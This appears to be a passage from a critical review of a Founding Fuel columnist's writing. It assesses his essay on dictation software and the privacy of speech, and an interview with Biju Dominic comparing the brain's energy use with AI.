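The February column returned to Sriram and his books. Assisi compared book recommendations from people with ChatGPT's and decided that the people did better. The lists overlapped a good deal, and all of them included Ramachandra Guha's *India after Gandhi*, P Sainath's *Everybody Loves a Good Drought* and Amartya Sen's *The Argumentative Indian*. The title that surprised him, Suketu Mehta's *This Land Is Our Land*, came from ChatGPT, although in 2017 he had thought that leading a reader somewhere unexpected was the human's job.

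None of the 28 headlines is about AI and jobs, or about the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe. Assisi comes closest to discussing jobs in the opening of his 2018 column on universal basic income. Founding Fuel's list of his older articles, headed by *Life is unfair. Deal with it*, includes one in which he asks whether "Homo Sapiens" should regulate AI "to survive the onslaught". He doesn't use this language of catastrophe in his later essays on AI. Other writers cover AI in business for Founding Fuel. Arjo Basu and Debleena Majumdar, for instance, have written about strategy and, in a series, about how AI agents will change work.

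### Thinking out loud

Assisi's best piece on AI is *When Thinking Starts Making Noise*, a 2026 Founding Fuel essay about speech-to-text software. He promised his team he would dictate the whole essay, but he typed most of it.

He had tried dictation software before, but the older tools could not handle Indian accents. Then a friend recommended WisprFlow. Within days he was pacing the room and talking to his laptop, sometimes discovering his argument halfway through a sentence. He was able to use ideas he would normally have lost, while others that had seemed clever in his head "collapsed embarrassingly" once he spoke them. His dictated passages were longer and looser than his typed ones, and occasionally livelier. A company founder who now dictates almost everything told him, "Typing felt like manufacturing. Talking felt like thinking."

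Assisi disagrees, at least about difficult work. He argues that typing is slow enough for a writer to edit almost without noticing, while speech is too fast for that. So he dictates when he wants to get his thoughts out without worrying about grammar or order, and types when each sentence has to build on the one before.

This is sensible advice for people who write like Assisi, though his evidence is mostly his own experience. He opens the essay by remembering editors who could dictate a front-page story without a pause, and he concedes that a person can learn to speak slowly and deliberately, so some of what he blames on speech may just be lack of practice. He also makes the change sound further along than it is. He writes that WhatsApp has become "voice-first" for millions of people, but by the figures in his 2024 column on voice notes, they made up 5% of the messages sent each day (seven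 billion of 140 billion).

Assisi is more original on privacy. One day he was dictating something personal while somebody moved around elsewhere in the house. He lowered his voice, then stopped talking. Typing had never caused this problem, because a person sitting three feet away cannot tell whether you are writing a resignation letter or ordering groceries. Keyboards, he concludes, are "privacy technologies", and people are giving up that privacy for convenience without giving it much thought. (He overreaches when he adds that people first adopted keyboards because they allowed silence. Offices bought typewriters for speed and legibility, and the machines made a terrible noise.)

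The loss of privacy also changed how he thought. He needs room for bad first attempts, such as half-formed arguments and reactions he may later reverse. On a keyboard he could delete these before anyone saw them, but when he dictated, he began censoring himself before he spoke.

He also worries about voice software storing what people say. People could once count on speech disappearing, he writes, but the software turns it into a searchable record, and a recording also captures hesitation, tiredness and emotion. He asks whether we trust these systems with too much of "the raw material from our evolving minds".

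This is a real concern, but it has less to do with speaking than he suggests. Google Docs also keeps earlier versions of what people type, including sentences they later deleted, while some speech-to-text programs run entirely on the user's own computer and send nothing to a company. Whether speech is stored therefore depends on the product, but the family can overhear it whichever product he uses. The essay is also hard to reconcile with his column on Neuralink, since someone who won't dictate a half-formed thought when others are home should probably be wary of connecting his brain to a computer.

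Some of Assisi's alarm about the industry comes from Ben Butterworth, who turned to dictation after repetitive strain injuries and arm surgery and has since dictated hundreds of thousands of words. Butterworth told him that some software appeared able to capture information from the user's screen as well as their speech, and called parts of the industry "user hostile". But Butterworth also makes a speech-to-text app, DuckType, and stands to gain if people distrust his competitors. Assisi mentions the app without pointing out this conflict of interest. He doesn't name the products Butterworth meant, so readers can't check the claim against a privacy policy, and he quotes no company in reply. The claim is plausible, because reading the screen would help an app with tasks such as spelling an email recipient's name. It is a good reason to check an app's settings before dictating anything sensitive,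 but it isn't evidence against any particular company.

### Biju Dominic on information and decisions

Assisi also interviewed Biju Dominic, co-founder of the behavioural science consultancy FinalMile, about his book *Micro Stimuli*. Dominic argues that more information does not lead to better decisions. Founding Fuel's written summary of the conversation, *The 20-Watt Brain vs. The Megawatt LLM*, sets out Dominic's ideas and attributes none to Assisi.

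Dominic argues that the brain evolved to save effort because it runs on about 20 watts. Of the 11 million bits of data it processes, only 77 reach conscious thought, and it makes most of its 35,000 daily decisions through mental shortcuts. People therefore persuade one another largely through "exformation", the shared knowledge that a speaker can leave unsaid. For example, followers immediately grasp the beliefs behind Gandhi's spinning wheel or the Christian cross, which would take pages to explain. Dominic wants organisations, and eventually AI, to reduce information to such simple cues, especially because most phone interactions in 2025 lasted less than a second.

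The comparison with AI is weak. The 200,000-watt machine in the summary is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which is not a large language model and used that much power at most. It beat a human grandmaster, so in that case the extra processing did produce better decisions. A language model also divides its power among many users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, about what a 20-watt brain uses in a minute.

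Dominic is more convincing about communication. A 60-slide presentation can give people too many facts to act on. But cues that influence people unconsciously can mislead them as easily as help them, which is a good reason to follow Assisi's older advice and look at the data. Symbols also depend on what people already know. A spinning wheel sums up Gandhi's philosophy only for someone who has already learned it, so everyone else still needs the long explanation.
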